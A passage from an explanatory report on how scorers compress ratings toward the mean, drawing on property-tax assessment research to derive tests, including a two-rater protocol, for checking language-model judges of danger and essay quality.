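If compression is uniform, the slope also determines how far too high or too low the scores at each end are on average, apart from any constant offset. In the danger-score example, the slope is one-half and the most dangerous tenth of cases average 17.5 points above the mean, so their scores are on average 8.8 points too low. Scores for the safest tenth are on average 8.8 points too high.

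A report on a judge should give the errors at the two ends separately, whereas the VEI gives only the difference between them. Adding 8.8 points to every danger score would not change that difference, but it would make the scores right on average for the most dangerous tenth and 17.5 points too high for the safest tenth.

IAAO's ranges are percentages of a ratio, so they don't carry over to ratings. A sensible tolerance for a judge would depend on the decision its ratings are used to make. A half-point error at the top of the scale may not matter if the alarm level is three points lower, but it matters a lot if the most dangerous cases score only just above that level.

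### Good averages with bad extremes

Developers more often report correlation and average error, and both can look good even when the highest and lowest scores are wrong. The three homes are an extreme case, with a correlation of 0.999 between assessed values and sale prices but a compression slope of only 0.73. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever its slope.

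Average error can hide the problem because extreme cases are rare. Suppose a judge rates the danger of 100 cases from 1 to 10. Five cases are truly at 1, thirty each are at 4, 5 and 6, and five are at 9. The judge scores all the middle cases correctly, but it gives the cases at 1 a score of 3, and the cases at 9 a score of 7. The results are:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Scores that are exactly right | 90% |
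| Average signed error | 0 |
| Average absolute error | 0.2 points |
| Correlation | 0.94 |
| Rank correlation | 1 |
| Compression slope | 0.64 |
| Average signed error for cases at 1 | +2 |
| Average signed error for cases at 9 | −2 |

The judge looks excellent in the first five rows, but an alarm set at 8 would miss all five of the most dangerous cases.

Copying the VEI too closely would miss this as well. Its rules split 100 cases into quarters. The highest quarter contains the five cases at 9 and twenty cases at 6, so its median error is zero. The lowest quarter's median error is also zero. A median is useful to assessors because a few strange sales can't distort it, but for a danger judge the few unusual cases may be the ones that matter. The average error in a narrow group at each end, such as all the cases truly at 9, is a better measure.

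Adding extreme cases to the test set can even make the correlation look better. If the set had 20 cases at each of the five levels and the judge behaved the same way, 40% of its scores would be wrong instead of 10%. The average absolute error would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 points, but the correlation would also rise, from 0.94 to 0.98, because the cases are more spread out. The average error at each true level would stay the same. A developer can therefore include extra extreme cases to measure the ends more precisely, as Zhang and colleagues did with their clock drawings, but the resulting correlation isn't comparable with one from an ordinary sample.

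Evaluations of property models often don't check whether errors vary with property value, either. Acevedo Villena and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of machine-learning valuation, where 82% of the studies reported the root mean squared error and only 14% reported the price-related differential (PRD).

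## How can real compression be told from a statistical artefact?

A judge that always reports the exact truth will still look compressed if a developer checks it against ratings that contain random errors. Suppose true danger has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, as in the earlier example, and a human rater is right on average but makes errors with a variance of 50. The ratings then have a variance of 150, and the judge's slope against them is

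Cov(judge, rating) ÷ Var(rating) = 100 ÷ 150 = 0.67.

The regression toward the mean comes from the rater's errors. The cases that the rater puts at 80 include many milder ones that got a high rating by chance, so the true danger of the whole group averages 70. The judge correctly gives the group 70 on average, and the developer wrongly concludes that the judge underrates dangerous cases by ten points. Averaging several independent raters reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The slope would be 0.91 with five raters and 0.95 with ten.

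The developer could instead group the cases by the judge's score and measure how much the average rating rises per point of score. Errors in the ratings then average out within each group, but errors in the judge's scores bias the test in the opposite direction. The table shows the results of both tests for the perfect judge and for the two scorers from the danger example.

| Scorer | True compression slope | Rise in score per point of rating | Rise in rating per point of score |
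|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Best prediction | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Raw reading | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Grouping items by the score they received tests only whether the average true value in each group matches that score. The best prediction therefore passes even though it is compressed toward the mean, while the raw reading seems to exaggerate even though it is right on average for items of any given true value.

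Together, the two tests put limits on the compression slope. If the rating errors are unrelated to both the true values and the scores, the slope is at least the rise in score per point of rating and at most 1 divided by the rise in rating per point of score. These limits are 0.33 and 1 for the best prediction, and 0.67 and 2 for the raw reading.

### The dispute over sale prices

Property researchers have argued about these two tests since the 1970s. *A Review of Vertical Equity Measures in Property Assessments* (Quintos, Foster and colleagues, 2023), written for an IAAO task force, traces the history. In 1972, Paglin and Fogarty proposed regressing assessed values on sale prices. If the overall level of assessments is right, a slope below 1 indicates regressivity. Cheng did the same with logarithms in 1974, and the log slope in the previous section is Cheng's slope minus 1. The review's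 text reverses the direction of both tests, but its results use the correct direction. Both tests treat the sale price as the true value.

A sale price also reflects how keen the buyer was and how hurried the seller was. Kochin and Parks (1982), in *Vertical Equity in Real Estate Assessment*, therefore treated the assessment as a forecast. If an assessor has used the available data efficiently, the forecast error should be uncorrelated with the assessment. They reversed Cheng's regression, regressing the log of the price on the log of the assessment. A slope of 1 indicates equity, and a slope above 1 indicates regressivity.

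Kochin and Parks were right about the errors in prices, but their remedy tests calibration by score, meaning whether homes given the same assessment are worth that amount on average. An assessor who knows little about each home can pass this test while overvaluing cheap homes on average. Owners of cheap homes have a complaint if their homes are assessed at more than they are worth, which depends on whether assessments are correct on average among homes of the same true value.

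The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. *Vertical Inequity in the Taxation of Real Property* (Sirmans, Diskin and Friday, 1995) applied several tests to the same sample of owner-occupied homes in Miami from 1991. Assessments were regressive by the Paglin–Fogarty and Cheng tests, but progressive by the Kochin–Parks test and by a test that Clapp had proposed in 1990 as a compromise.

Quintos and colleagues compared the tests on sets of 3,000 simulated homes whose true values they knew. They created fair, regressive and progressive assessments, each with and without an added error of about 10% that depended on the home's age. When prices had no errors, the Paglin–Fogarty and Cheng tests were right in all six scenarios, while the Kochin–Parks test, Clapp's test and the PRB wrongly judged the fair assessments unfair. When prices had errors, the price-based tests tended to mistake fair assessments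 for regressive ones, and the other three tended to mistake them for progressive ones. The Kochin–Parks test also missed real regressivity when the assessments had age-related errors.

The false alarms in that study were statistically significant but tiny. The simulated price errors had a standard deviation of at most about 2.5%, which would lower Cheng's slope from 1 to 0.993. A standard deviation of 10% would lower it to 0.90, which an assessor could easily mistake for a real problem. The simulation used a single sample for each combination of errors and scenario, so it shows the direction of each test's bias but not how often the test is wrong.

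### Values produced by regression

*Measures of Vertical Inequality in Assessments* (McMillen and Singh, 2022) shows that regression-based tests are biased toward finding regressivity. The bias is worst when the assessor estimated the values by regressing sale prices on home features. If the assessor then runs the Paglin–Fogarty test on the same sales, the slope equals the model's R², as it does for any least-squares scorer.

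The earlier derivation assumed that the model was predicting the true value, so it treated the whole gap below 1 as real compression. When prices are noisy, part of the gap is real compression and part is noise in the prices. With the variances from the start of this section, and sale prices in place of ratings, a model that predicts every home's true value exactly has an R² of only 0.67, even though it misvalues no home. If the model captures only half the variance in true values, its R² is 0.33 and its real compression slope is 0.5. R² alone isn't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from noise. The same is true for a reward model or essay scorer trained to predict individual human ratings.

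Quintos and colleagues also valued 5,374 homes in Belfast with four regression models and ran 13 tests on each set of values. Every test except Kochin–Parks indicated regressivity for all four models. For the model with the least information about the homes, Cheng's slope was 0.67 and the Kochin–Parks slope was 0.95. Under the limits given earlier, the true slope could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.05. The agreement among twelve tests therefore doesn't establish that the values were regressive, because most of them treat the sale price as the true value and would make the same mistake.

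### Averaging the reference with the score

The PRB groups homes by the average of sale price and assessed value, as the previous section described. The equivalent for a judge is to average each score with its rating and measure how the signed error changes as this average rises:

slope = ½ [Var(score) − Var(rating)] ÷ Var(average).

The result depends on whether the scores or the ratings vary more. For the perfect judge, the scores have a variance of 100 and the ratings 150, so the slope is −0.22. That is closer to the correct value of zero than the −0.33 from grouping by ratings alone, but it still wrongly indicates compression. If the judge's errors were as large as the rater's, the two biases would cancel and the slope would be zero.

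Random error can widen the spread of a compressed judge's scores enough to hide the compression. A judge with a compression slope of one-half and random errors with a variance of 125 has scores with a variance of 25 + 125 = 150, the same as the ratings, so it passes a test that compares the two spreads. McMillen and Singh propose measures based on whole distributions, such as comparing the Gini coefficients of prices and assessments. This also compares spreads, so noise in either prices or assessments can still distort it.

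Orthogonal regression can also be used. It fits a line by its perpendicular distance from each point to allow for errors in both variables. Kane and Mroch (2020), in *Orthogonal Regression, the Cleary Criterion, and Lord's Paradox*, point out that it addresses a different question from ordinary regression and makes different assumptions about errors. The standard version assumes that errors are the same size in both variables. This version gives a slope of 0.78 for the perfect judge, which has no errors.

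### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is a third measurement that is related to a home's true value but not to the errors in its price or assessment. A researcher groups homes by this variable and calculates how much the average price and the average assessment rise from one group to the next. The price errors average out because they are unrelated to the grouping. Dividing the rise in assessment by the rise in price gives an estimate of the compression slope.

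Clapp built an instrument from two measurements, price and assessment. It equals 1 if a home is in the top third by both, −1 if it is in the bottom third by both, and 0 otherwise. An unusually high price can't put a home in the top group unless the assessment is high too. But the instrument isn't independent of the errors, since a home whose price is too high is still more likely to reach the top group. Clapp's test is therefore a compromise, like the PRB. Quintos and colleagues note that both measures lean toward regressivity when prices are less reliable than assessments, and toward progressivity when assessments are less reliable.

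Neighbours' sale prices come closer to an independent measurement. In *Why Are Residential Property Tax Rates Regressive?*, Amornsiripanitch compared American homes that were sold in the same year and had the same tax rate and public services. The instrument for each home was the average log price of other sales in its census tract, excluding those in its own block group, a smaller area within the tract. The exclusion is meant to keep the instrument unrelated to the error in the home's own price. With this instrument, the log slope moved from −0.323 to −0.079, so Amornsiripanitch attributes about three-quarters of the apparent regressivity to errors in sale prices.

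That share is uncertain because neighbours' prices reflect only the part of a home's value that neighbours share. Suppose half the variance in value comes from the neighbourhood and half from features of the house itself, such as the state of the kitchen, and the assessor sees only the neighbourhood. The true compression slope is then one-half, but the instrument gives 1 because neighbours' prices are unrelated to the state of the kitchen. If the assessor saw only the house, the true slope would also be one-half, but the instrument would give zero. So the corrected figure understates regressivity if assessors mainly miss features of individual houses, and overstates it if they mainly miss features of neighbourhoods. Amornsiripanitch argues that assessors often leave out neighbourhood features.

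### Checking a judge with two raters

Two people can rate the same essay or transcript, whereas a home rarely sells twice in the same month. A second rating is a better instrument than neighbours' prices because it measures the same case in full. The developer groups the cases by rater 1's ratings and compares the judge's scores with the ratings from rater 2, whose errors did not affect the grouping.

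In the running example, the cases that rater 1 scores at 80 have an average true danger of 70. Rater 2's errors are unrelated to rater 1's, so rater 2 also gives these cases 70 on average. The perfect judge does too, so its apparent ten-point error disappears when it is compared with rater 2 instead of rater 1. The best prediction gives these cases only 60, so it shows real compression, with scores ten points too low for this group.

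The developer should also put rater 2 through the original, flawed test, as if rater 2 were the judge. This is the placebo. Rater 2's slope against rater 1 is 100 ÷ 150 = 0.67, the same as the perfect judge's, although neither compresses the scale. A judge shows evidence of compression only if its slope is below the placebo slope. Dividing the first by the second gives the corrected slope:

Cov(judge, rater 1) ÷ Cov(rater 1, rater 2).

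Swapping the raters gives Cov(judge, rater 2) ÷ Cov(rater 1, rater 2). If the raters' errors are independent, the denominator is the variance of the true values. In both versions, the perfect judge then gets 100 ÷ 100 = 1 and the best prediction gets 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5, which are both correct. If the raters' scores have equal variances, the correction amounts to dividing the original slope by the correlation between the raters, so a developer can apply it to an older dataset that reports only that correlation.

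Sunkavalli used this design, including the placebo, in the essay comparison, where compression appeared on some sets but not others. The Brazilian essays had only one reference score each, so Sunkavalli treats the compression measured on them as an inflated upper bound.

The correction makes the slope estimate less precise. With 100 cases, the perfect judge's corrected slope would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.83 to 1.17, and with 1,000 cases about 0.95 to 1.05. Extreme cases are rare, so a developer may want to pay for second ratings mainly on the cases that rater 1 scored very high or very low. This selection doesn't bias the corrected slope as long as the analysis groups by rater 1. The swapped version no longer works, and would give the perfect judge a slope of 0.83 if the selection doubled the variance of rater 1's scores.

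### When raters share their errors

The design depends on the two raters making unrelated mistakes, but two people reading a long transcript may both miss a hidden exploit, and two teachers may both overrate polished prose. Shared errors bring back part of the artefact that the design is meant to remove. If half the error variance in the example is common to both raters, the covariance between their scores rises from 100 to 125, and the perfect judge's corrected slope falls to 0.80.

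Errors that raters share can hide real compression if the judge makes them too, which is plausible for a model that learned from human ratings. A judge with a true slope of 0.5 that fully shares the raters' common error would have a corrected slope of 0.6.

The developer can't tell from two ratings how much error the raters share, but can calculate how much would explain the result without any compression. If the judge doesn't share that error, it would have to make up 20% of the covariance between the raters to explain a corrected slope of 0.8. It would have to make up 50% to explain a slope of 0.5, which is much harder to believe for trained raters working separately.

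Running a language model twice doesn't provide two independent raters, because both runs share the same systematic errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that juries built from repeated samples add little when their errors are correlated, and argues that reports on judges should estimate this dependence. Two people aren't independent raters either if one saw the other's rating or they discussed the case before settling on their scores.

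Human raters may also compress the scale. If rater 2's average score rises by only 0.8 points per point of true value, a judge that compresses scores equally will have a corrected slope of 1, because the test measures compression relative to rater 2. Some compression is unavoidable on a bounded scale. If the two versions of the corrected slope differ by more than chance would explain, and the developer didn't select cases by rating, the raters are probably using the scale differently.

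### Scales that run out

Bounded scales cause another artefact when a developer compares changes in scores. Suppose the developer edits transcripts to make each one two points more dangerous, on a scale that ends at 10. A judge that responds perfectly raises a mild case from 4 to 6, but can raise a severe case only from 9 to 10. A difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in one group with the change in another, would find the judge half as sensitive to added danger in severe cases, solely because the scale ends at 10. The pre-registered audit *Difference-in-Differences on a Censored Rating Scale Can Manufacture an Effect* (2026) is named after this problem. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, describe the method as problematic for limited outcomes in general and recommend models designed for them, such as a Poisson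 model for counts.

A judge can create its own floor by rarely using the lowest score. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far language models encourage users' one-sided emotional attachment to them, repeated its whole analysis with a second judge that rarely gave a 0. This raised the average control score from 0.29 to 1.21. The two judges ranked the tested models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98). But the benchmark measures effects as treatment minus control, so the higher control scores shrank or reversed the effects for the models with the lowest control scores. The number of negative effects rose from 1 to 8 out of 24. *CoMPASS* therefore relies on the ranking and treats the effect sizes as specific to the first judge.

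One check for this problem is a Tobit model, which treats a score at the limit as "at least this high" or "at least this low" and estimates what the scores would have been on an unlimited scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used one on survey answers about policy risks and found no evidence that the top of the scale was hiding an effect. The model usually assumes that the unlimited scores have normally distributed errors. It also can't correct for a judge that avoids the top score, because that judge's scores pile up just below the limit and the model treats them as exact.

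A developer can also check whether the effect persists when scores start away from the limit of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether showing judges a prior score changes their own scores, and found that they mostly fell. Scores still fell by an average of 0.23 points (interval 0.10 to 0.34) among combinations of model and task that had not started near the ceiling of 5. Regression toward the mean can't easily explain this drop, because combinations selected for lower starting scores would tend to score higher later.

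### A test protocol

A developer who wants to know whether a judge compresses the scale could proceed as follows.

1. Decide which error matters. To find out whether the judge underrates dangerous cases, test whether it is unbiased by true value. Grouping by the judge's score answers a different question.
2. Collect two human ratings per case, from people who have seen neither each other's ratings nor the judge's score. A few hundred cases is a reasonable minimum, with extra cases that rater 1 placed near the ends.
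3. Group the cases by rater 1. In each group, subtract rater 2's average from the judge's average, and report the highest and lowest groups separately.
4. Run rater 2 through the single-rating test as a placebo, and divide the judge's slope by the placebo slope. Resample whole cases to get a confidence interval.
5. Report how much of the covariance between the raters would have to be shared error for the compression to disappear.
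6. Count how often the judge and the raters use the end scores, then repeat the test without the groups that rater 1 placed at the ends. Don't drop cases by the judge's score, because that would select on the judge's own errors.

*Skewed Score*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, can help estimate uncertainty. It models scores as a function of both the grader and the item, so a developer can estimate how human and automated graders differ while comparing the AI systems they grade. Separating compression from noise still requires human ratings with independent errors.

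## What has property assessment found, and what causes it?

Assessments look regressive in nearly every American county when researchers compare them with sale prices. Berry examined 26 million home sales from 2007 to 2016 in more than 2,600 counties, leaving out California, which reassesses homes when they sell. Within a county and year, the slope of the log assessment ratio on the log sale price was −0.34, so the ratio falls by about 21% when the sale price doubles. Berry's paper gives the fall as 34%, but that misreads the slope. Of the 1,749 counties with at least 1,000 sales, 1,701 had a negative slope.

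In Chicago, 1,015 homes sold for exactly $100,000 between 2007 and 2016, and their average assessed value was $151,585. Another 149 sold for exactly $1 million, with an average assessed value of $647,030. At the same statutory tax rate, owners in the first group would pay 2.3 times the effective rate of owners in the second. Berry finds a similar pattern nationally, with assessment ratios about twice as high in the cheapest tenth of homes as in the most expensive tenth.

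Part of such a gap could arise because cheap and expensive homes are in different districts, with different tax rates and services. Amornsiripanitch therefore compares only homes that sold in the same year and the same tax code area, within which all homes have the same statutory rate and public services. The median area contains only 65 parcels of land. In a 2021 draft covering more than 21 million single-family sales, the log slope was still −0.31. The median effective tax rate was 46% higher in the cheapest tenth of homes than in the most expensive tenth.

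More recently, *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 and found negative log slopes in 98% of counties. However, all three studies bought their records from the same data broker, CoreLogic, now called Cotality. Smith and colleagues warn that the broker's sales aren't representative of the counties' own records, and that the measured level of regressivity depends on the data source.

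### How much of it is noise in sale prices?

All these slopes use the sale price as the true value, so noise in prices makes them too steep. Berry and Amornsiripanitch disagree about how large this bias is.

Berry ran a simulation in which every assessment was exactly right and each sale price was the assessment plus random noise. Noise of 10% produced a log slope of only −0.02. It took noise of 35% to 40% to match the real slope, which Berry considers implausible. The effect is small because home values within a jurisdiction vary so much that 10% noise makes up only about 2% of the variance in log prices. (In the simulation of 3,000 homes described in the previous section, the homes were much more alike, so the same noise would do far more damage.)

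Berry also looked at 1.7 million homes that sold twice, at least three years apart. The first sale price predicted the second much better than the assessment did. If the gap between the first price and the assessment were pure luck, the first price would not help predict the second once the assessment was taken into account. So at least part of the gap is real value that assessors missed.

Amornsiripanitch's correction is much larger. In the 2021 draft, using neighbours' sale prices as an instrumental variable shrank the slope from −0.31 to −0.12, which would mean that noise explains about 60% of the original slope. In the later version described in the previous section, which used neighbours' prices from a slightly wider area, the share was about three-quarters.

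For noise alone to explain the change from −0.31 to −0.12, it would have to make up about 22% of the variance in log prices within a tax code area. If log prices there had a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the noise in a typical price would be about 23%. That seems like a lot to come from bargaining skill and luck. Some of the change probably occurs because this instrument can't capture value that is peculiar to one house.

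Another of Amornsiripanitch's tests does capture that kind of value. For homes with a fairly recent earlier sale, it replaces the assessment with the earlier price, updated by a local price index. The earlier buyer saw the kitchen, so the earlier price should reflect it. The replacement reduced the log slope by about 30%. The remaining 70% is roughly an upper limit on the share due to noise, because it also includes the effects of renovations since the earlier sale and errors in the index.

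Berry also grouped homes by the median sale price in their census tract, which averaged out most of the noise in individual prices. The resulting slope was about half as steep as the raw one, though this comparison misses any regressivity within a tract. When he used the Census Bureau's median home values instead, 68% of counties were regressive, compared with 97% using individual sale prices.

Together, these tests suggest that real regressivity is common but much weaker than the raw slopes imply. Amornsiripanitch calculates that owners of the cheapest tenth of homes nationally paid an average of $590 a year too much, or 45% of their average tax bill, while owners of the most expensive 1% paid $3,904 too little. The calculation uses each sale price as the home's true value, so noise in the prices inflates these dollar estimates too.

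### What assessors don't know about a home

Assessors usually know a home's size, age and number of rooms, but they rarely see inside. Berry argues that some regressivity may be unavoidable as long as buyers can see important features that assessors can't.

The gap in assessors' knowledge seems large. When Berry regressed sale prices on assessed values in each county, the average R² was only 0.46, and the middle half of counties ranged from 0.25 to 0.67. Simulated noise of 20% in sale prices would have left an average R² of 0.90, so noise probably explains only a small part of the missing variance. The rest must come from missing data or poor models, which are hard to separate without seeing each county's model.

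Amornsiripanitch tested for one kind of missing data, the quality of the neighbourhood. In some tax code areas, adding neighbourhood characteristics to the features of the house greatly improved price predictions. Assessments were more regressive in those areas, as we would expect if assessors were leaving neighbourhood quality out. In a 2018 survey cited by Smith and colleagues, only a third to a half of local assessors had used detailed location data in their analyses.

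Many assessors' offices also use crude methods. Smith and colleagues cite a 2019 IAAO survey in which only 16% of offices used automated valuation models. The others relied on methods such as tables of standard values for each feature or comparisons with a few similar homes that staff picked by hand. Such surveys aren't representative, but there is little better evidence because most offices publish nothing about how they value homes.

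### Does better information make assessments fairer?

Smith and colleagues tested the effect of information directly. In each of 2,059 counties, they trained two lasso models, which are linear regressions with a penalty that drops weak predictors. One used three features of each property, and the other used up to twelve more. Both also used the timing of the sale. They then tested the models on the most recent year of sales.

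Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. This count leaves out any county where accuracy improved but the change in fairness was too small to detect, so it doesn't mean that accuracy gains bring fairness gains 99.9% of the time.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained random forests to predict sale prices from counties' existing assessments and the timing of the sale, with and without census data on the neighbourhood, such as income and education. They used 1,619 counties in states that don't cap assessment increases. Adding the census data significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 238 counties, and improved both in 229 of these. It tended to lower the predicted values of cheap homes and raise those of expensive ones. But it isn't a general fix, because in most counties at least one of the two measures didn't change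 significantly.

A short formula explains why accuracy and fairness usually improve together, and when they don't. With A as assessed value and P as sale price,

log slope = ½ [Var(log A) − Var(log A − log P)] ÷ Var(log P) − ½.

The second variance is the variance of the errors. The log slope moves up toward zero if the errors shrink or if the assessments spread out. Adding information to a least-squares model does both, because variance that was unexplained becomes variance in the predictions. Smith and colleagues' results are therefore close to what theory predicts, but they are useful because they show that the prediction holds for real counties with limited data.

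Under the formula, a model can also become more accurate and more regressive at once, if the variance of its assessments falls by more than its error variance does. Smith and colleagues give a similar formula. They acknowledge that their findings may not extend to other changes in modelling, because their experiments mainly varied the data.

### Caps, old valuations and appeals

Some regressivity comes from tax rules rather than valuation. Many states limit how much an assessment can rise each year, so a home's assessed value can fall far behind its price where prices rise quickly. New York City caps assessment increases for one- to three-family houses at 6% in a year and 20% over five years. A city commission found median assessment ratios of 2.1% in Manhattan, where prices had boomed, and 5.2% in Staten Island, where they had risen more slowly. But caps don't seem to explain the national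 pattern. Berry found no significant difference in regressivity between states with and without them, and he cites research that found Chicago's cap was mildly progressive.

Old valuations can have a similar effect. Home prices in Detroit collapsed during the Great Recession, especially in poorer neighbourhoods, and the assessor was slow to lower its valuations. According to research that Berry cites, the average home that sold there in 2010 had an assessed value 11 times its price.

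Detroit was an extreme case, however. When Amornsiripanitch kept only homes that assessors had revalued in the year of sale, the national slope shrank by less than 10%. Local gains from revaluing more often may be larger. Hou, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment frequency and equity of the property tax*, compared Philadelphia with 15 similar cities after Philadelphia adopted a new valuation programme in 2013. They found that more regular reassessment improved equity, though by different amounts in different communities. The programme also moved assessments to true market value, which may explain part of the improvement.

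Owners of expensive homes appeal more often, which could also make assessments regressive. Berry and Amornsiripanitch both tested this with data from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and has unusually many appeals. Berry found that appeals made assessments slightly more regressive, while Amornsiripanitch found essentially no change. In both studies, the assessments were already regressive before anyone appealed.

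Appeals can make assessments more accurate but less fair. Suppose an assessor overvalues some cheap homes and some expensive ones, and only the owners of the expensive ones appeal. Correcting their assessments reduces the average error, but the cheap homes are still overvalued, and their owners now pay a larger share of the tax.

### Cook County's puzzling results

Cook County has replaced its valuation methods, and the evidence on the results seems mixed. Route Fifty's *How One County Fixed Its Broken Property Tax System* (2023) reports that in 2018 the cheapest homes there had an effective tax rate nearly twice that of the most expensive. A new assessor, Fritz Kaegi, then hired data scientists who introduced machine learning. After the 2022 assessments, Berry told Route Fifty that some cheaper homes had been assessed at 25% or even 45% above market value, and that this was "almost entirely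 gone". The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi’s Reforms* (2025) quotes a later evaluation by Berry, which found that regressivity had been "dramatically reduced" between 2019 and 2024. The office is promoting its own record, but Berry is an outside researcher who had documented its earlier failures.

The county made its biggest change of model in 2021. According to Acevedo Villena and colleagues, it had used separate linear regressions for each township, tried both linear and tree-based models in 2019 and 2020, and then moved to a single LightGBM model for the whole county. They cite a 2026 working paper by Meng Liu, which found that assessment ratios fell less steeply as prices rose after the 2021 reform than before it.

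Yet in the comparison described earlier, Acevedo Villena and colleagues found that LightGBM was more regressive than a linear regression on test sales from November 2023 to the end of 2024. They then retrained both models and tested them again on 26,641 sales from 2025.

| | Linear, 2023–24 | LightGBM, 2023–24 | Linear, 2025 | LightGBM, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² for prices | 0.799 | 0.894 | 0.799 | 0.904 |
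| Average absolute error | $90,092 | $75,655 | $99,371 | $78,484 |
| PRB | −0.016 | −0.091 | −0.029 | −0.106 |
| PRD | 1.042 | 1.069 | 1.052 | 1.079 |
| VEI | −11.6% | −26.5% | −17.3% | −28.6% |

LightGBM's typical error was also smaller than the linear model's on the log scale, at 0.289 compared with 0.322 in the first test. Ignoring any difference in the models' average errors, the formula above means that LightGBM could have a steeper log slope only if its valuations were much less spread out than the linear model's.

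### What a straight line hides

The linear model is less fair than its PRB suggests. Its PRB of −0.016 is well within the adopted range, but its PRD and VEI are both outside theirs. The model's ratios are high for the cheapest homes and then bend as prices rise. PRB is based on a straight-line fit, and a line fitted to such a curve can be nearly flat.

LightGBM's PRB is misleading in a different way, because most of the problem is in the cheapest tenth of homes. Their median ratio was 1.15 in the first test and 1.19 in the second, while the medians for the other nine tenths were all below 1. If the ratio were 0.94 throughout those nine tenths, the VEI in the first test would still be about −22%. Owners in the cheapest tenth would pay an effective tax rate about 22% higher than everyone else, while owners of moderately cheap homes would pay the same rate as owners of the most expensive ones.

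So a reform could flatten the overall slope and still leave the owners of the cheapest homes paying too much. Anyone checking whether a reform worked needs the ratios for each price group as well as the slope.

### How a reform can help when its model looks worse

Liu's finding and the model comparison concern different questions. Liu compared assessments before and after a reform that changed the model, pooled the whole county and brought in richer data. In the model comparison, Acevedo Villena and colleagues trained both models on the same sales, from before and after the reform, and tested them only on sales made after it. Their linear model isn't a reconstruction of the old township models, and they gave it far more information than a crude assessment would use.

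Some invented numbers show how both results can hold. Suppose the variance of log prices is 1:

| | Variance of log assessments | Variance of errors | Log slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, old data | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.40 |
| Linear model, new data | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.20 |
| Flexible model, new data | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.30 |

A county that moves from the first row to the third makes its assessments more accurate and less regressive, as Cook County seems to have done. A researcher who later compares the second and third rows finds that the flexible model is more accurate but more regressive. In this example, the better data reduced regressivity, and the change of model reversed half of that reduction.

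We don't know whether Cook County's reform divides up this way, because the linear and LightGBM models differed in more than their type. The researchers also ran their own version of the county's system, without the later reviews and appeals that shape official assessments. A cleaner test would run the old and new models on both the old and new data, then compare all four combinations by price group.

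### Which lessons carry over to other scorers

The effect of missing information should carry over to any scorer trained to predict a true value. A risk model that gets only a short summary of what an AI agent did will tend to give mild and severe cases similar scores. Giving it the full record should make its scores more accurate and less compressed. A prompted judge might not respond the same way, so its developer would have to test it.

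The Cook County results also suggest that a developer who replaces a scorer with the most accurate model available could make the extreme scores worse, so it's important to compare candidates at both ends of the scale. Which end is worse depends on the task. The problem in Cook County is mainly with the cheapest homes, but that is no reason to expect a danger judge to do worse on mild cases than on severe ones.

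Noise is likely to be a bigger problem for judges than for assessors. Even Amornsiripanitch's large correction implies that noise makes up only about a quarter of the variance in log prices. In the rubric study from the first section, one human rater's scores correlated at only 0.483 with another's. If the raters' errors were independent and similar in size, about half the variance in a single rating would be noise. A raw slope against one rater's scores would then greatly exaggerate compression.

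Caps, reassessment cycles and the sizes of the slopes are specific to property tax. Tax bills also depend mostly on how a home's ratio compares with its neighbours' ratios. If an assessor overvalues every home by 10%, the local government can lower the tax rate and collect the same amount from each owner. An alarm that goes off at a fixed level of danger has no such adjustment, so a judge that scores every case too low will miss dangerous ones even if it doesn't compress the scale.

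## Do language-model judges compress the quality of written work?

Language-model judges scored weak Brazilian practice essays too high and strong ones too low. In an August 2026 audit of 12 judges and 2,377 essays, Sunkavalli split the 977 Brazilian essays into fifths by their human scores. On the 1,000-point scale, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the main hypotheses and tests before collecting data, but this comparison was an exploratory addition.

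These figures combine compression with each judge's offset, which is its average difference from the human scores. The offsets span 219 points, and the average judge scored 88 points below the humans. Without that 88-point offset, the errors would be about +150 points for the weakest fifth and −128 for the strongest, so the compression itself is nearly symmetrical. If every judge compressed the scale equally, the most lenient would overrate the weakest fifth by 180 points and underrate the strongest by 98. The harshest would underrate the weakest fifth by 39 points and the strongest by 317.

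Offsets also change easily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some judges' offsets by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, raising some and lowering others. A school that updates its judge or rewrites its rubric could therefore raise or lower all its students' scores even if the compression stayed the same.

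### How much of the Brazilian result is noise?

Each Brazilian essay has only one human score, taken from a website where students submit practice essays, and this makes the compression look greater than it is. In the audit, a typical judge's scores have a standard deviation of about 137 points, compared with 180 for the human scores, and the average correlation between the two is 0.52. The compression slope against the human scores is therefore roughly 0.52 × 137 ÷ 180, or about 0.4.

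Noise alone could explain this only if it made up 60% of the variance in the human scores. Two people's scores for the same essays would then have a correlation of 0.4. Scores from the trained raters of the audit's English essays had correlations of 0.62 to 0.77. If the website's graders were equally consistent, the real slope would be between about 0.5 and 0.65, but the dataset doesn't identify them, and they may have been less consistent.

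The two-rater check described earlier provides a cleaner test on the English essays. The table shows its results for eleven judges as a share of each set's score range. The offsets are averages across the judges, and the changes in error are for the median judge.

| Essay set | Offset | Change in error from weakest to strongest essays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24% | −14% |
| 2 | −14% | No compression found |
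| 7 | −31% | −27% |
| 8 | −8% | +8% |

The positive figure for set 8, the long narrative essays, means that the typical judge was harsher on weak essays than on strong ones.

The judges compressed scores the most in the sets where they were harshest. Four sets are too few to establish a link, but rarely giving high marks would produce both effects, because it would lower the average score and reduce the best essays' scores the most. The bottom of the scale also limits how far a harsh judge can lower the scores of weak essays.

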